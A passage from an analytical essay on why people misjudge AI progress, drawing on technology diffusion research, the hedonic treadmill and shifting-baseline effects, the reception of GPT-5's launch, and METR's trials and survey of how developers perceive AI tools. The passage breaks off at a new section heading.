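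Some early failures were also a good reason to give up on a particular company. In October 2023 a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, and California suspended the company's permits. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024. People who gave up on Cruise after the accident were right, but giving up on Waymo too would have been a mistake.

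IBM's Watson is a similar case. After it won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, IBM promoted it as a way to help doctors choose cancer treatments. The results disappointed hospitals, and doctors who gave up on Watson for good missed very little. In 2022 IBM sold much of its health business.

An early failure can reveal the limits of a whole method, even if a different method later succeeds. In 1966 a committee advising the American government reported that machine translation was no substitute for human translators and saw no immediate prospect of a useful system. Researchers at the time relied largely on dictionaries and hand-written rules, which never produced translations good enough for general use. Good machine translation came decades later, from systems that learned from large collections of translated text. The committee judged the existing systems correctly, but anyone who concluded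 from its report that machines would never translate well was wrong.

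## False beliefs about how technology is adopted

People who have never used an AI system can still form a low opinion of it by looking at whether others have adopted it. They may reason that if AI were as capable as its makers say, most companies would already depend on it and the economy would look different. Anyone who reasons this way assumes that people adopt a useful technology almost at once. Other common beliefs about adoption tend to make people expect too much of AI, such as the belief that technology now spreads faster than ever, or that everyone who mocked an invention turned out to be wrong.

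### The electric motor

Factories took about four decades to switch to electric motors. Before the switch, a factory usually had a single steam engine or water wheel. It turned long metal shafts along the ceiling of every floor, and these drove the machines through leather belts (Devine, 1983, *From Shafts to Wires*). Every shaft turned all day even if only one machine was working, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory.

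Electricity probably first drove factory machinery in 1883. Electric motors then made up the following shares of the power capacity that drove machines in American factories:

| Year | Share |
| --- | --- |
| 1889 | about 0.3% |
| 1899 | under 5% |
| 1919 | just over 50% |
| 1929 | about 78% |

At first, factory owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and changed nothing else. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms. Later, factories used a separate motor for each small group of machines, and eventually one for each machine. Managers could then arrange machines in the order they were used, instead of in rows under a shaft. New buildings could be lighter and single-storey because the walls no longer held up heavy shafts, and workers could alter one department without stopping the others.

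The largest gains therefore required new factories, and most owners already had a factory that worked. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute the slow adoption before the 1920s largely to this. They find that total factor productivity (output relative to the labour and capital used) in American manufacturing had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades, but grew by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Someone judging the electric motor by productivity statistics in 1910 would have badly underestimated it.

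Factory electrification is a more complicated case than comparisons with AI often suggest. According to Devine, steam was still cheaper for large factories in the early 1890s, so adoption was slow at first partly because electric power had a real disadvantage. The price of electricity fell substantially only after about 1914. David and Wright reject a purely technological explanation of the productivity gains of the 1920s. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and industrial wages had risen by 50–70% relative to other prices, which gave employers new reasons to use labour efficiently. Investors were also willing to fund new plants. The electric motor might have taken even longer to raise productivity in a different economy.

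Useful practices can spread slowly even when nobody has to rebuild a factory. Hannemyr (2003) recalls in *The Internet as Hyperbole* that an experiment had shown by 1601 that citrus fruit prevents scurvy, but the British Navy didn't adopt oranges and lemons on long voyages until 1795. In the meantime, citrus had to compete with many other supposed remedies.

### Measuring the delay

Economists have estimated such delays for many technologies at once. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention, with shorter delays for newer technologies. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo) extended this work to 31 technologies in 139 countries and found an average delay of 41 years.

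These figures are diffusion lags, but only in a narrow sense. Fink and colleagues estimate how long a technology takes to arrive in a country, and treat how intensively people then use it as a separate question. They infer the date of arrival from the shape of later growth. In a simplified form of their model,

log(use in year *t*) = *a* + *b* · *t* + *c* · ln(*t* − *τ* − *D*)

where *τ* is the year of invention and *D* is the lag. A higher *a* means more intensive use, while *b* and *c* describe the long-run trend and the bend in the curve. The last term climbs steeply just after the technology arrives and then flattens, so a country whose curve is still steep probably received the technology recently.

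| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag in years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

Adoption lags have become shorter over time. Fink and colleagues estimate that the lag is about 1.1% shorter for each year later a technology was invented, which halves it every 62 years. In advanced economies, where lags were shorter to begin with, halving takes about a century.

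Part of this trend comes from how researchers measure it. A technology invented in 2009 can't show a 40-year lag in data that end in 2023. For 4G, the data count people within range of a network, whether or not they use it. The start dates are also debatable. Fink and colleagues date the electric car from a 1973 General Motors prototype, but people were driving electric cars in the 1890s. They also deliberately chose technologies that became widespread, so the average leaves out those that never did.

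By this measure, ChatGPT's lag would be close to zero in most countries, because anyone there with an Internet connection could try it within days. For AI, how intensively people use it matters more than how soon it arrives. On average, developing economies use the technologies in the study about half as intensively as advanced economies do, even after adopting them.

The average of 41 years is also a poor forecast for any particular technology, because the lags range from 2 to 119 years. Someone who expects AI to be adopted as slowly as the electric motor, or as quickly as the Internet, has picked one case out of many.

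### Fifty million users

Around 2000, people often claimed that radio took 38 years to reach 50 million users, television 13, and the Internet only four. In January 2001 Hannemyr and his helpers found several hundred versions of this claim, most without a source. The earliest he could find was a graph in a 1997 report by the investment bank Morgan Stanley, with about 50 million American radio users in 1960. Hannemyr estimates there were 149 million that year.

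In April 1998 the US Department of Commerce put the graph's claim into words. It dated the Internet from 1993, when the web browser Mosaic appeared, and cut Morgan Stanley's five years to four. It also counted Internet users worldwide, although the figures for radio and television were American. The claim then changed as people repeated it. A newsletter, citing a Goldman Sachs report, applied the same numbers to Asia, and The Observer put the figure for the World Wide Web at just over three years. Two academics then cited The Observer for a claim about the whole world.

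Hannemyr recounted American users, starting from the year in which each technology took roughly its present form:

| Years since start | Telephone (1878) | Radio (1920) | Television (1945) | Internet (1989) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.6 million | 17 million | 16 million | 6.1 million |
| 10 | 0.9 million | 56 million | 80 million | 79 million |

The telephone took about 43 years to reach 50 million people, while radio, television and the Internet each took less than ten. The population had also grown, so 50 million people was a smaller share of it for the later technologies. After ten years, radio and television had each reached nearly half of Americans, and the Internet had reached less than 30%. These figures are rough, because Hannemyr counted everyone in a household with the technology as a user.

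His result also depends on his start dates, as he acknowledges. The Los Angeles Times (1997) reported in December that just over 50 million Americans used the Internet, so four years is about right if the count starts with Mosaic. That was about 20% of the population, whereas radio had reached about 15% after five years and television about 11%. Even with the start date most favourable to it, the Internet spread only somewhat faster than radio, not nearly ten times as fast.

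The most common mistake in such comparisons is to measure adoption from different stages of each technology's development. Gizmodo criticised a chart by the news site Vox that dated radio from 1897 and television from 1926, when inventors were still demonstrating them. But the chart dated the mobile phone from 1983 and the Internet from 1991, when ordinary customers could begin to buy access. This adds decades to the adoption times of only the older technologies.

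The claim persisted after Hannemyr corrected it. He notes on his website that a 2004 article in a leading computing magazine cited him as having shown that the Internet spread faster by "several magnitudes". He had used those words to describe the belief he went on to refute.

Newer versions of the comparison include apps and games. According to MacRumors' *'Angry Birds Space' Reaches 50 Million Downloads in Under Six Weeks* (2012), the game reached that number in 35 days. But the figure counts downloads, not users, and the game was a new title in an already famous series. It also ran on phones and computers people already owned, whereas a household that wanted a radio in 1922 had to buy one.

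ChatGPT's record has similar problems. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated from web traffic that it had 100 million monthly users two months after its launch, and news reports called it the fastest-growing consumer application in history. ChatGPT was free and ran in a browser, so people could try it in a minute. Five months later, Meta's social network Threads collected 100 million sign-ups in five days because people could join with their Instagram accounts, but it lost more than half of its users within weeks.

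Some people who try a new technology don't keep using it. This happened with the Internet too. The Los Angeles Times reported that more than ten million Americans had already stopped using it by 1997. Early user counts are therefore good evidence that people were curious and that access was cheap, but they don't show how useful people found the technology.

### Sceptics in collections of quotations

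Enthusiasts often answer doubts about AI with a list of experts who dismissed earlier inventions. The best-known example is probably a remark attributed to Thomas Watson, the head of IBM, that there was a world market for maybe five computers. Nobody has found a record of him saying it. The most likely source is a report of unexpectedly high demand. At a shareholders' meeting in 1953, his son, Thomas Watson Jr., said that IBM had expected a sales trip to bring in five orders for a particular machine, but it had brought in 18.

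Robert Metcalfe, who co-invented the Ethernet standard for connecting computers, really did predict in the magazine InfoWorld in 1995 that the Internet would collapse in 1996. Elon University has preserved part of his reasoning. A survey had found that 37 million North Americans had tried the Internet in the previous three months. Metcalfe expected most of them to surf for a few hours and go back to watching television, and companies to then discover that nobody read their web pages. He was right to distinguish trying the Internet from continuing to use it, but wrong to expect most people to stop. In 1997 he put a copy of the column in a blender and ate it in front of an audience.

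Even if every quotation were genuine, a collection of them couldn't show that sceptics are usually wrong. Suppose critics dismiss 100 new technologies, of which 20 succeed. The critics are right about the other 80, but their remarks about those forgotten products don't get reprinted. A collection drawn only from the 20 successes makes critics look as if they were always wrong, and it would look the same if 60 had succeeded. This is survivorship bias, the error of drawing conclusions only from the cases that lasted.

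People who dismiss an invention can also be right that it has little use at the time, even if they are wrong about its future. Hannemyr gives the example of Francis Ronalds, who demonstrated a working electric telegraph to the British naval authorities in 1816. The Navy saw no reason to replace its visual signals. The telegraph spread decades later, when Samuel Morse had perfected his code and railways needed a way to keep trains from colliding on single tracks.

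### How many people and firms use AI

Estimates of AI adoption differ so much that people can find one to support almost any view. The US Census Bureau asks a large sample of firms whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. Until late 2025 it asked about AI "in producing goods or services", and the share that said yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10%. The bureau then began asking about AI in any business function, which also covers tasks such as writing job advertisements, and the share jumped to about 18%. Someone who missed the change of wording would think that adoption had nearly doubled in a few weeks. On the new question, the share rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026).

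The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming survey people instead of firms. They found that 54.6% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI in August 2025, nearly three years after ChatGPT's release. By their comparison, about 20% of people used personal computers three years after the first mass-market model, and about 30% used the Internet at the same stage.

| Measure | Date | Result |
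| --- | --- | --- |
| Firms using AI to produce goods or services (Census Bureau) | Autumn 2025 | about 10% |
| Firms using AI in any function (Census Bureau) | 2026 | 22% |
| Adults aged 18 to 64 using generative AI (Bick and colleagues) | August 2025 | 54.6% |
| Work hours spent using generative AI (Bick and colleagues) | August 2025 | 5.7% |

These numbers are consistent with each other. Most American firms are very small, and the Census Bureau's headline share gives a shop with three employees the same weight as a bank with 100,000. People can also use AI at home, or at work without telling their employer. The household survey counts someone who asks a chatbot for one recipe as a user, along with a programmer who works with AI all day. The share of work hours is probably the most informative of the four for judging AI's effect on the economy. It is small but was rising, from 4.1% in November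 2024.

OpenAI announced that ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in November 2023, 800 million in October 2025 and 900 million in February 2026. The first two figures imply a doubling about every eight months, and the last two a much slower rate. Some slowdown was inevitable, since 900 million users can double only three times in a world of about eight billion people. Weekly users are better evidence of continued use than sign-ups, but someone who asks one question in a week counts the same as someone who uses ChatGPT for 50 hours of work.

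Firms' use of AI has grown faster than its reported effect on their earnings. McKinsey, a consulting firm, reports in *The state of AI in 2026* that 40% of firms with annual revenue above $1 billion are scaling AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share reporting any effect on earnings before interest and tax stayed at 37%. This could be because firms need time to reorganise before they earn anything from agents, as an optimist might say, or because agents don't do enough to be worth the money, as a sceptic might. One year of answers from managers isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

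The claim that 95% of companies' AI pilots fail, the most widely quoted evidence of failure, comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a 2025 report by the NANDA project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The researchers interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at conferences, and reviewed more than 300 public AI projects. They counted a specialised tool as a success only if users or executives reported a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit.

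According to the report, 60% of organisations had evaluated specialised tools, 20% had reached a pilot, and 5% had put one into successful use. So 95% of all organisations had no successful tool, but most of them had never run a pilot. Among those that had, the failure rate was about 75%. General chatbots did better, and about 40% of organisations reported deploying one. Employees used their own AI tools for work at over 90% of the companies. The sample was small and not random, so even the corrected figures are rough. NANDA also develops technology for connecting AI agents, and the report recommends that companies buy tools that remember and learn, so NANDA has an interest in finding that existing tools fall short.

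### From low impact to low capability

The argument that AI must be weak because it has changed so little has a capable advocate in the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In an essay of December 2025, *Thoughts on AI progress*, he called the appeal to diffusion lags "cope" for missing abilities. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If AI could do office work as well as a human employee, firms would adopt it very quickly.
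2. Firms pay AI companies only a tiny fraction of what they pay people for such work.
3. Therefore, AI can't yet do office work as well as a human employee.

Patel supports the first premise by comparing AI with a new recruit. Hiring someone is risky because the firm can't be sure how good they are, and the recruit may need months to learn the job. An AI that matched a person could read all the firm's documents in minutes, and the firm could copy it once it had learned the work. Firms constantly hire people despite these difficulties, so they should be even more eager to hire such an AI.

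A technology can have little impact at first even if it works well. In 1899, electric motors drove less than 5% of factory capacity, although they were already good enough to transform factories once owners rebuilt them. The same could be true of AI if firms first have to reorganise their records, retrain their staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes. AI's impact could then be low because firms change slowly, even if the technology is already capable.

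This reply works well against the claim that today's AI is useless, but less well against Patel's argument. An electric motor couldn't adapt to a factory designed for steam, so people had to adapt the factory. But a good employee can cope with disorganised records and unclear instructions, so if firms have to reorganise before AI is useful to them, AI still lacks an ability that people have. The closer AI comes to replacing a worker outright, the less a diffusion lag can explain why firms don't use it.

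The first premise is still too strong. Firms may face legal limits on what they can automate, and managers may distrust an AI that would do well. AI also improves so quickly that a firm that spends a year testing a system before buying it will be using an outdated one, so a survey of that firm provides little evidence about the newest models.

Patel says that AI hasn't reached human level yet but expects it to improve enormously, so his conclusion isn't an underestimate of progress either. It would be a mistake to infer that AI can't do much because few firms use it, and then that it won't do much soon. Adoption often follows an S-curve, as the electric motor's did, and someone near the bottom of the curve can't tell from the current level of adoption how steep it will become.

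### AI as normal technology

Slow diffusion may also be the right forecast. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for this in their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean that AI will transform the economy over decades, at a speed that people and institutions set. They count even electricity and the Internet as normal technologies.

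Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products, and adopting them. A laboratory can release a much better model in an afternoon, but a hospital has to find out whether a product based on it is safe. They give the example of a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its developer reported good results and hundreds of hospitals used it, but it missed two-thirds of cases when independent researchers tested it at one hospital system. After that, a hospital has good reason to introduce the next tool slowly, even if it scores better on a benchmark.

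Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that people are adopting AI faster than earlier technologies. They object that Bick and colleagues' comparison leaves out how many hours people spend using AI, and that a personal computer in the 1980s cost far more than a free chatbot. Both objections are fair, and the figure of 5.7% of work hours supports them. But the comparison still shows that price and access, which held back many earlier technologies, are smaller obstacles for AI.

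AI might also speed up its own adoption. An AI agent can write the software that connects it to a firm's records, or train the staff who will use it. People had to redesign factories around the electric motor, so the motor will be a misleading guide if AI agents do much of the reorganising themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that regulators, courts and customers would still need time to trust the result. This objection is stronger in medicine or aviation than in programming, where a firm can test much of an agent's work in minutes. AI companies' revenue has also grown faster than most forecasters expected, which suggests that at least some customers aren't waiting to adopt AI.

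So far the economy has behaved much as the argument implies, and as most forecasters expected. So someone who expects AI to take 20 years to transform hospitals, rather than two, may not be underestimating anything.

The argument that adoption is slow has much less bearing on what AI systems will be able to do. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI will soon outperform people by a wide margin at many important tasks, but that view needs its own evidence, because a hospital's slowness to adopt AI doesn't slow down a laboratory training a model. A forecaster who predicts lower benchmark scores for next year because firms are slow to adopt AI has confused capability with adoption.

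## Habituation and the hedonic treadmill

People who use AI every day know more about it than people who judge it by adoption figures, but they also get used to it. ChatGPT astonished many of its users in late 2022, and within a year or two some of them were complaining about its prose. Writers who blame habituation for low expectations of AI often cite the hedonic treadmill, an idea from the psychology of happiness.

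The psychologists Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell described the hedonic treadmill in a 1971 essay. Luhmann and Intelisano (2018), in *Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being*, explain it in terms of an adaptation level, at which circumstances feel neither good nor bad. People enjoy whatever is above this level and dislike whatever is below it. But each new experience moves the level towards itself, so a pay rise that feels wonderful at first may feel normal a few months later. Satisfaction returns towards where it started, and only another improvement can raise it again. Brickman and Campbell thought that people adapt to bad changes in the same way, and that they also compare themselves with others, so a pay rise might not please someone whose colleagues got a larger one.

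### Lottery winners and accident victims

Brickman and two colleagues published the best-known test of the idea in 1978. They compared 22 lottery winners and 29 people with paralysis from accidents with 22 people who had been through neither. The winners weren't significantly happier than the comparison group. The accident victims were less happy than the comparison group, but happier than one might have expected. Many people took the study as proof that no event changes happiness for long.

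The study was too weak to prove that. With only 22 winners, the researchers could easily have missed a modest effect. They also hadn't measured anyone's happiness before the win or the accident, so they couldn't tell how it had changed. And the accident victims hadn't fully adapted. In *Beyond the Hedonic Treadmill* (2006), Diener, Lucas and Scollon calculated from the original data that the victims were about 0.75 standard deviations less happy than the comparison group, which most psychologists would call a large difference.

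Later researchers followed the same people for years, before and after major events. Diener and colleagues report that Germans who married became happier for a short time and then, on average, returned to their earlier level. Germans who divorced or lost their jobs stayed less satisfied with their lives. Widows and widowers took about eight years to recover almost completely. Responses to the same event also varied widely. Some people were still happier many years after their wedding, while others ended up less satisfied than before it.

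The best evidence on lottery winners comes from Sweden. *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini, 2020) surveyed 3,362 lottery players 5 to 22 years after they had won, or failed to win, prizes of various sizes. Each $100,000 won raised life satisfaction by 0.037 standard deviations, a small effect that showed no sign of fading with time. The effect on happiness was smaller and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Years after the win, then, people with larger prizes still judged their lives to be better, though they may not have felt happier.

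### What the treadmill predicts

Shane Frederick and George Loewenstein wrote down a formula for adaptation in 1999, which Luhmann and Intelisano reproduce. Let *X*(*t*) be how good something is at time *t*, and *A*(*t*) the person's adaptation level. Then

*A*(*t*) = *a* · *X*(*t* − 1) + (1 − *a*) · *A*(*t* − 1)

where *a* is the speed of adaptation, between 0 and 1. In a simple version, the person's pleasure is *X*(*t*) − *A*(*t*), the amount by which the thing exceeds what they are used to. The full version adds a constant for things that are always pleasant, and makes people less sensitive to differences far from their adaptation level.

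Suppose a chatbot improves from 0 to 40 on some scale of quality, and its users adapt at a speed of 0.5. One company releases the improvement in four equal steps, and another releases it all at once:

| Period | Pleasure with four small steps | Pleasure with one large step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 40 |
| 2 | 15 | 20 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 10 |
| 4 | 18.75 | 5 |

Both groups of users end up with the same chatbot. The second group got a moment of delight that the first never had, and will probably remember the release as a breakthrough. But the first group's pleasure doesn't fade while the steps continue. If the chatbot gained another 10 points in every period, their pleasure would level off at 20. By this formula, a product keeps pleasing people while it improves steadily, and they tire of it after it stops improving. So even as an account of pleasure, the treadmill doesn't simply predict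 that people will grow bored with AI progress.

The formula also assumes that users know exactly how good the chatbot is in each period, and it has no terms for what they remember or expect. Someone who has had central heating for thirty years takes no pleasure in it on an ordinary day, but he still knows that the house is warm, may remember ice on the inside of the windows, and can expect the next boiler to use less gas. Similarly, a user may be bored by a chatbot and still judge accurately what it can do, how much it has improved and how good it will be next year.

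The hedonic treadmill is evidence that people stop being pleased by an improvement, not that they fail to notice it, forget it, or expect no more. Those last three errors are the ones that matter for underestimating AI progress, and each needs its own evidence.

Fading pleasure might still contribute indirectly to underestimates of AI progress. In some newer theories of adaptation, people get used to something because it stops attracting their attention. If so, a bored user might stop reading about new models or trying new features, and miss what changed. Diener and colleagues wrote in 2006 that nobody had tested these theories rigorously, and applying them to AI is an extrapolation because they are about happiness.

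### Shifting baselines

A better explanation for forgetting is shifting baseline syndrome, which the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described in 1995. He argued that each generation of scientists in his field treated the fish stocks at the start of their careers as normal. They measured losses from that point, so they overlooked the much larger loss since their predecessors' time.

Interviews with fishers in the Gulf of California later showed how quickly it can happen. On their best day, old fishers had caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper, a very large fish, as young fishers had on theirs. Few young fishers realised that large species had ever been common, although people who had caught them were still alive.

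AI users might judge progress in the same way. If the 50% time horizon doubles every six months, it grows by a factor of 64 in three years. Someone who always compares the newest model with the one from six months earlier will see a doubling each time, and may never notice the total growth. A student who first used a chatbot in 2025 has no experience with earlier ones to compare it with.

However, most of Pauly's evidence probably concerns people who never saw the original state. Most adults who use AI today remember a time before ChatGPT, so their baseline can shift only if they forget that time or stop thinking about it. In the experiment by Lammers and colleagues, participants remembered a few days of rapid growth in COVID-19 cases as flatter than it had been, which suggests that this is possible. But they were recalling published numbers, and people may remember their own experience of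 a tool better.

A shifted baseline also needn't lower anyone's forecast. A user who remembers only the past six months, and saw the horizon double in that time, can still predict another doubling. Cotra thought her forecast for 2026 was too low partly because she had used the average growth over seven years instead of growth in the most recent year, so forgetting the earlier years would have helped her.

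### Rarer errors, stricter users

Forgetting matters less if people can still see that each version is better than the last. An experiment on simple judgements suggests one way they might fail to see this.

*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) reports seven studies. In the first, students looked at 1,000 dots, one at a time, and said whether each was blue. The dots ranged from very purple to very blue. After 200 dots, the researchers began showing some students fewer blue ones. By the end, these students were calling dots blue that they would have called purple at the start. Students who saw a constant share of blue dots didn't change their judgements.

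The researchers call this prevalence-induced concept change. When examples of a category become rarer, people widen the category to include things they used to leave out. Participants did this even when the researchers warned them that blue dots would become less common or paid them to be consistent. When blue dots became more common, participants became stricter about what counted as blue. Levari and colleagues found the same widening when people judged whether faces were threatening and whether to reject proposals for scientific studies as unethical. They suggest that this may keep people from noticing progress on social problems.

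The same could happen with AI errors. In the following example, which uses invented numbers, a user rates 100 chatbot answers each year. Some are useless, some are useful but contain a factual slip, some are correct but clumsily written, and the rest are fine.

| | First year | Second year | Third year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Useless | 20 | 6 | 1 |
| Factual slip | 30 | 14 | 4 |
| Clumsy | 40 | 30 | 15 |
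| What the user calls a failure | Useless answers | Useless answers and slips | Any flaw |
| Failures by the user's count | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Failures by the first year's standard | 20 | 6 | 1 |

The chatbot's useless answers have fallen by 95% and its flawed ones from 90 to 20, but the user still reports that it fails one time in five. If she predicts next year's failures from her own experience, she will expect 20 again. Unlike the treadmill, this mechanism would make people both fail to notice progress and forecast too little of it. It also differs from deliberately changing a test, because the user doesn't know that her standard has changed.

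None of the seven studies involved AI, and their result may not carry over to it, because people who search for rare things often make the opposite error. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) point out that when people look for a particular object in a cluttered picture, they miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, because they become less willing to call an ambiguous item a target. Checking a long AI-written contract for mistakes is more like this kind of search than like judging dots. As mistakes become rarer, a lawyer might overlook a larger share of them and think the AI better than it is.

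People may also be right that AI fails them as often as it used to, because they give better tools harder work. A programmer who once asked for a single function may now ask for a whole application, and one in five of her requests may still fail by the standard she has always used. She would be wrong to conclude that the AI hadn't improved, but the mistake wouldn't come from a change in what she counts as failure.

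Researchers could separate these explanations by giving users a mix of old and new answers to the same questions, without labels or dates. Users whose standard had shifted would now reject old answers they had once accepted. If users judged the old answers as they had before, harder requests would be the more likely reason for the constant failure rate.

### GPT-5 in August 2025

GPT-5 shows how much depends on what people compare a model with. Its launch produced headlines about a slowdown, and Interconnects attributed the impression to frequent, small releases. METR's estimates at the time support that explanation:

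| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | GPT-5's horizon was longer by a factor of |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | a little over 5 minutes | about 25 |
| o3 | April 2025 | about 1.5 hours | about 1.5 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 2 hours 17 minutes | |

GPT-5 was a modest gain over o3, as reviewers who compared the two said, but o3 had come out only 16 weeks earlier. At the average pace between GPT-4 and GPT-5, a doubling every 6.2 months, the horizon should grow by a factor of about 1.5 in 16 weeks. So the step that people took for a slowdown was about as large as expected from the trend, and eight steps of that size would multiply the horizon by about 25. METR's uncertainty interval for GPT-5 ran from about one hour to nearly four and a half hours, so the close match is partly luck.

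People mistook a small step for slow progress without considering how little time it had taken. OpenAI encouraged this mistake by naming the model GPT-5. GPT-4 had come almost three years after GPT-3, and people expected GPT-5 to be a similar leap. But OpenAI had already released most of the improvement under other names, such as GPT-4o, o1 and o3. If it had not released those models before GPT-5, the same system would probably have astonished people, like the single large step in the earlier table.

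Some of the complaints had little to do with how fast AI was improving. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the day after the launch that a fault in the software that chooses between models had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". OpenAI had also removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and so many users protested that it soon restored the model for paying subscribers. Many of those who protested missed GPT-4o's warmer manner.

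Their protest fits opponent-process theory, which is related to the hedonic treadmill. In Luhmann and Intelisano's summary of the theory, people feel displeasure for a while after something pleasant ends, even if their pleasure in it had already faded. Users who no longer marvelled at GPT-4o could therefore still be upset to lose it. But their protest is evidence of attachment to a product, and someone who wants an old model back may still know that the new one is better at mathematics.

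### Gains that casual users don't see

Most people had no chance to get used to the biggest improvements before GPT-5, because they had never used the models that had them. A few days after the launch, Altman wrote that the share of users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users, and from 7% to 24% among ChatGPT Plus subscribers. So in July 2025, a typical free user knew about o1 and o3 only from the news, if at all.

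The Obsolete Newsletter's *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?*, from January 2025, argues that AI progress was becoming invisible to the public. Everyday users still saw chatbots make elementary mistakes, while within about a year AI had gone from barely beating chance to beating experts on PhD-level science questions. The author, a freelance journalist, had made the same error. In June 2024 he wrote that he had seen only marginal improvements since GPT-4, but he changed his mind when reasoning models appeared.

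News coverage didn't fill the gap. When OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, The Obsolete Newsletter found no mention of it on most big news sites. The next day, The New York Times, WIRED, The Wall Street Journal and Bloomberg had headlines suggesting that AI progress was slowing down. The newsletter's author said these stories contained important reporting and good reasons for scepticism, but he objected to the overall picture readers got.

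Even people with access to the best model may not see a difference if older models could already do what they ask. If a chatbot could write a good recipe or a polite letter in 2023, a better model has little room to improve on them, just as it has little room to raise its score on a saturated benchmark. These users can be right that the new model is no better for them, but they would be wrong to conclude that it is no better at anything. This effect doesn't depend on habituation, since they would see just as little difference if they tried both models for the first time on the same day.

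It leaves open how much the hidden gains matter. The essay's main evidence that they were already speeding up science was a paper reporting that AI helped materials scientists discover 44% more materials. MIT, where the paper's author had studied, later said the paper should be withdrawn from public discourse, and the journalist added a note to his essay. The remaining evidence is mostly benchmark scores, and METR notes a common worry that such scores overstate what AI can do in ordinary use. Casual users may therefore be missing real progress, but less than the scores suggest.

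### Whether developers notice the difference

METR's trial of experienced programmers casts doubt on how well they can judge AI progress, though they should be among the first to see it if casual users miss it because their tasks are too easy. In early 2025, 16 developers worked on 246 tasks in large open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. AI slowed them by 19%, but afterwards they estimated that it had reduced the time they needed by 20%.

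These developers overestimated AI, so the trial is evidence against the claim that users fail to appreciate it. But it also gives reason to doubt users' impressions. The developers misjudged the tools' effect on work they had just done by about 40 percentage points, and were wrong even about whether the tools had helped or hindered them. If people can't notice that difference, they may not notice the difference between two versions of a model. However, METR compared working with and without AI at one point in time, so the trial did not test whether people notice improvement.

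METR began a second trial in August 2025, and its results were harder to interpret. Developers who had also taken part in the first trial finished tasks about 18% faster with AI, and new recruits about 4% faster, but both estimates had wide confidence intervals that included no effect. By then many developers didn't want to work without AI, so some refused to take part and others held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. METR thought these were probably the people and tasks that AI helped most, so the true gain was probably larger. The change from a slowdown in the first trial to a likely speed-up in the second suggests that the tools became more useful during 2025, though the tasks in the two trials weren't fully comparable.

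### What workers remember and expect

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. It asked how much more *value* they produced with AI tools, which may differ from how much faster they worked. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an attractive dashboard that would have taken weeks by hand but that nobody much needed. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but gave lower answers to the questions about value. For one of those questions, METR also asked about the previous year and the next:

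| Date | Median value of work with AI, compared with no AI |
| --- | --- |
| March 2025, recalled | 1.3x |
| March 2026 | 2x |
| March 2027, predicted | 2.5x |

These workers don't seem to have overlooked a year of progress. They recalled a gain of 0.3 (a 1.3x multiplier) in March 2025 and reported a gain of 1 a year later, so they thought the benefit had more than tripled. Their memory also seems consistent with earlier reports, since METR points out that 1.3x is close to what the developers in its first trial believed at the time. If the workers' baselines had shifted, they should have remembered the earlier tools as nearly as useful as the current ones.

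The median respondent also said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month, which suggests that AI still mattered to them. METR considers this weak evidence because answers varied enormously and it had used an AI model to estimate people's salaries. Even so, people can value a tool highly after getting used to it.

The survey doesn't show whether the workers were right about how much AI helped them. They recalled that AI was giving them a gain of 30% at about the time when the first trial measured a slowdown. If they recalled too large a gain, usefulness may have risen by even more than they thought, unless they also exaggerated the 2x. METR has some reason to suspect that they did. Seven respondents gave at least two answers of 10x or more, and METR, which could inspect the public work of two of them, was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's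 own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. The sample also wasn't representative, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part.

Respondents remembered a rise of 0.7 over the past year but predicted a rise of only 0.5 over the next. Another rise of 0.7 would have put the 2027 figure at 2.7x, and growth by the same factor as the past year would have put it at about 3.1x. Habituation can't easily explain the lower prediction, because the median respondent remembered the improvement and still expected less to come. Respondents may have had good reasons, such as parts of their jobs that AI can't speed up, and nobody can check the prediction before March 2027.

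METR wants to repeat the survey with the same participants, which would allow a direct test of whether people forget AI progress. In 2027 METR could ask them how useful AI had been in March 2026 and compare their answers with the ones they gave at the time. If people who said 2x then remember it as 2.4x, they would be underrating how much AI has improved since, and if they remember it as 1.5x, they would be overrating it.

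## Disappointment over futures that did not arrive

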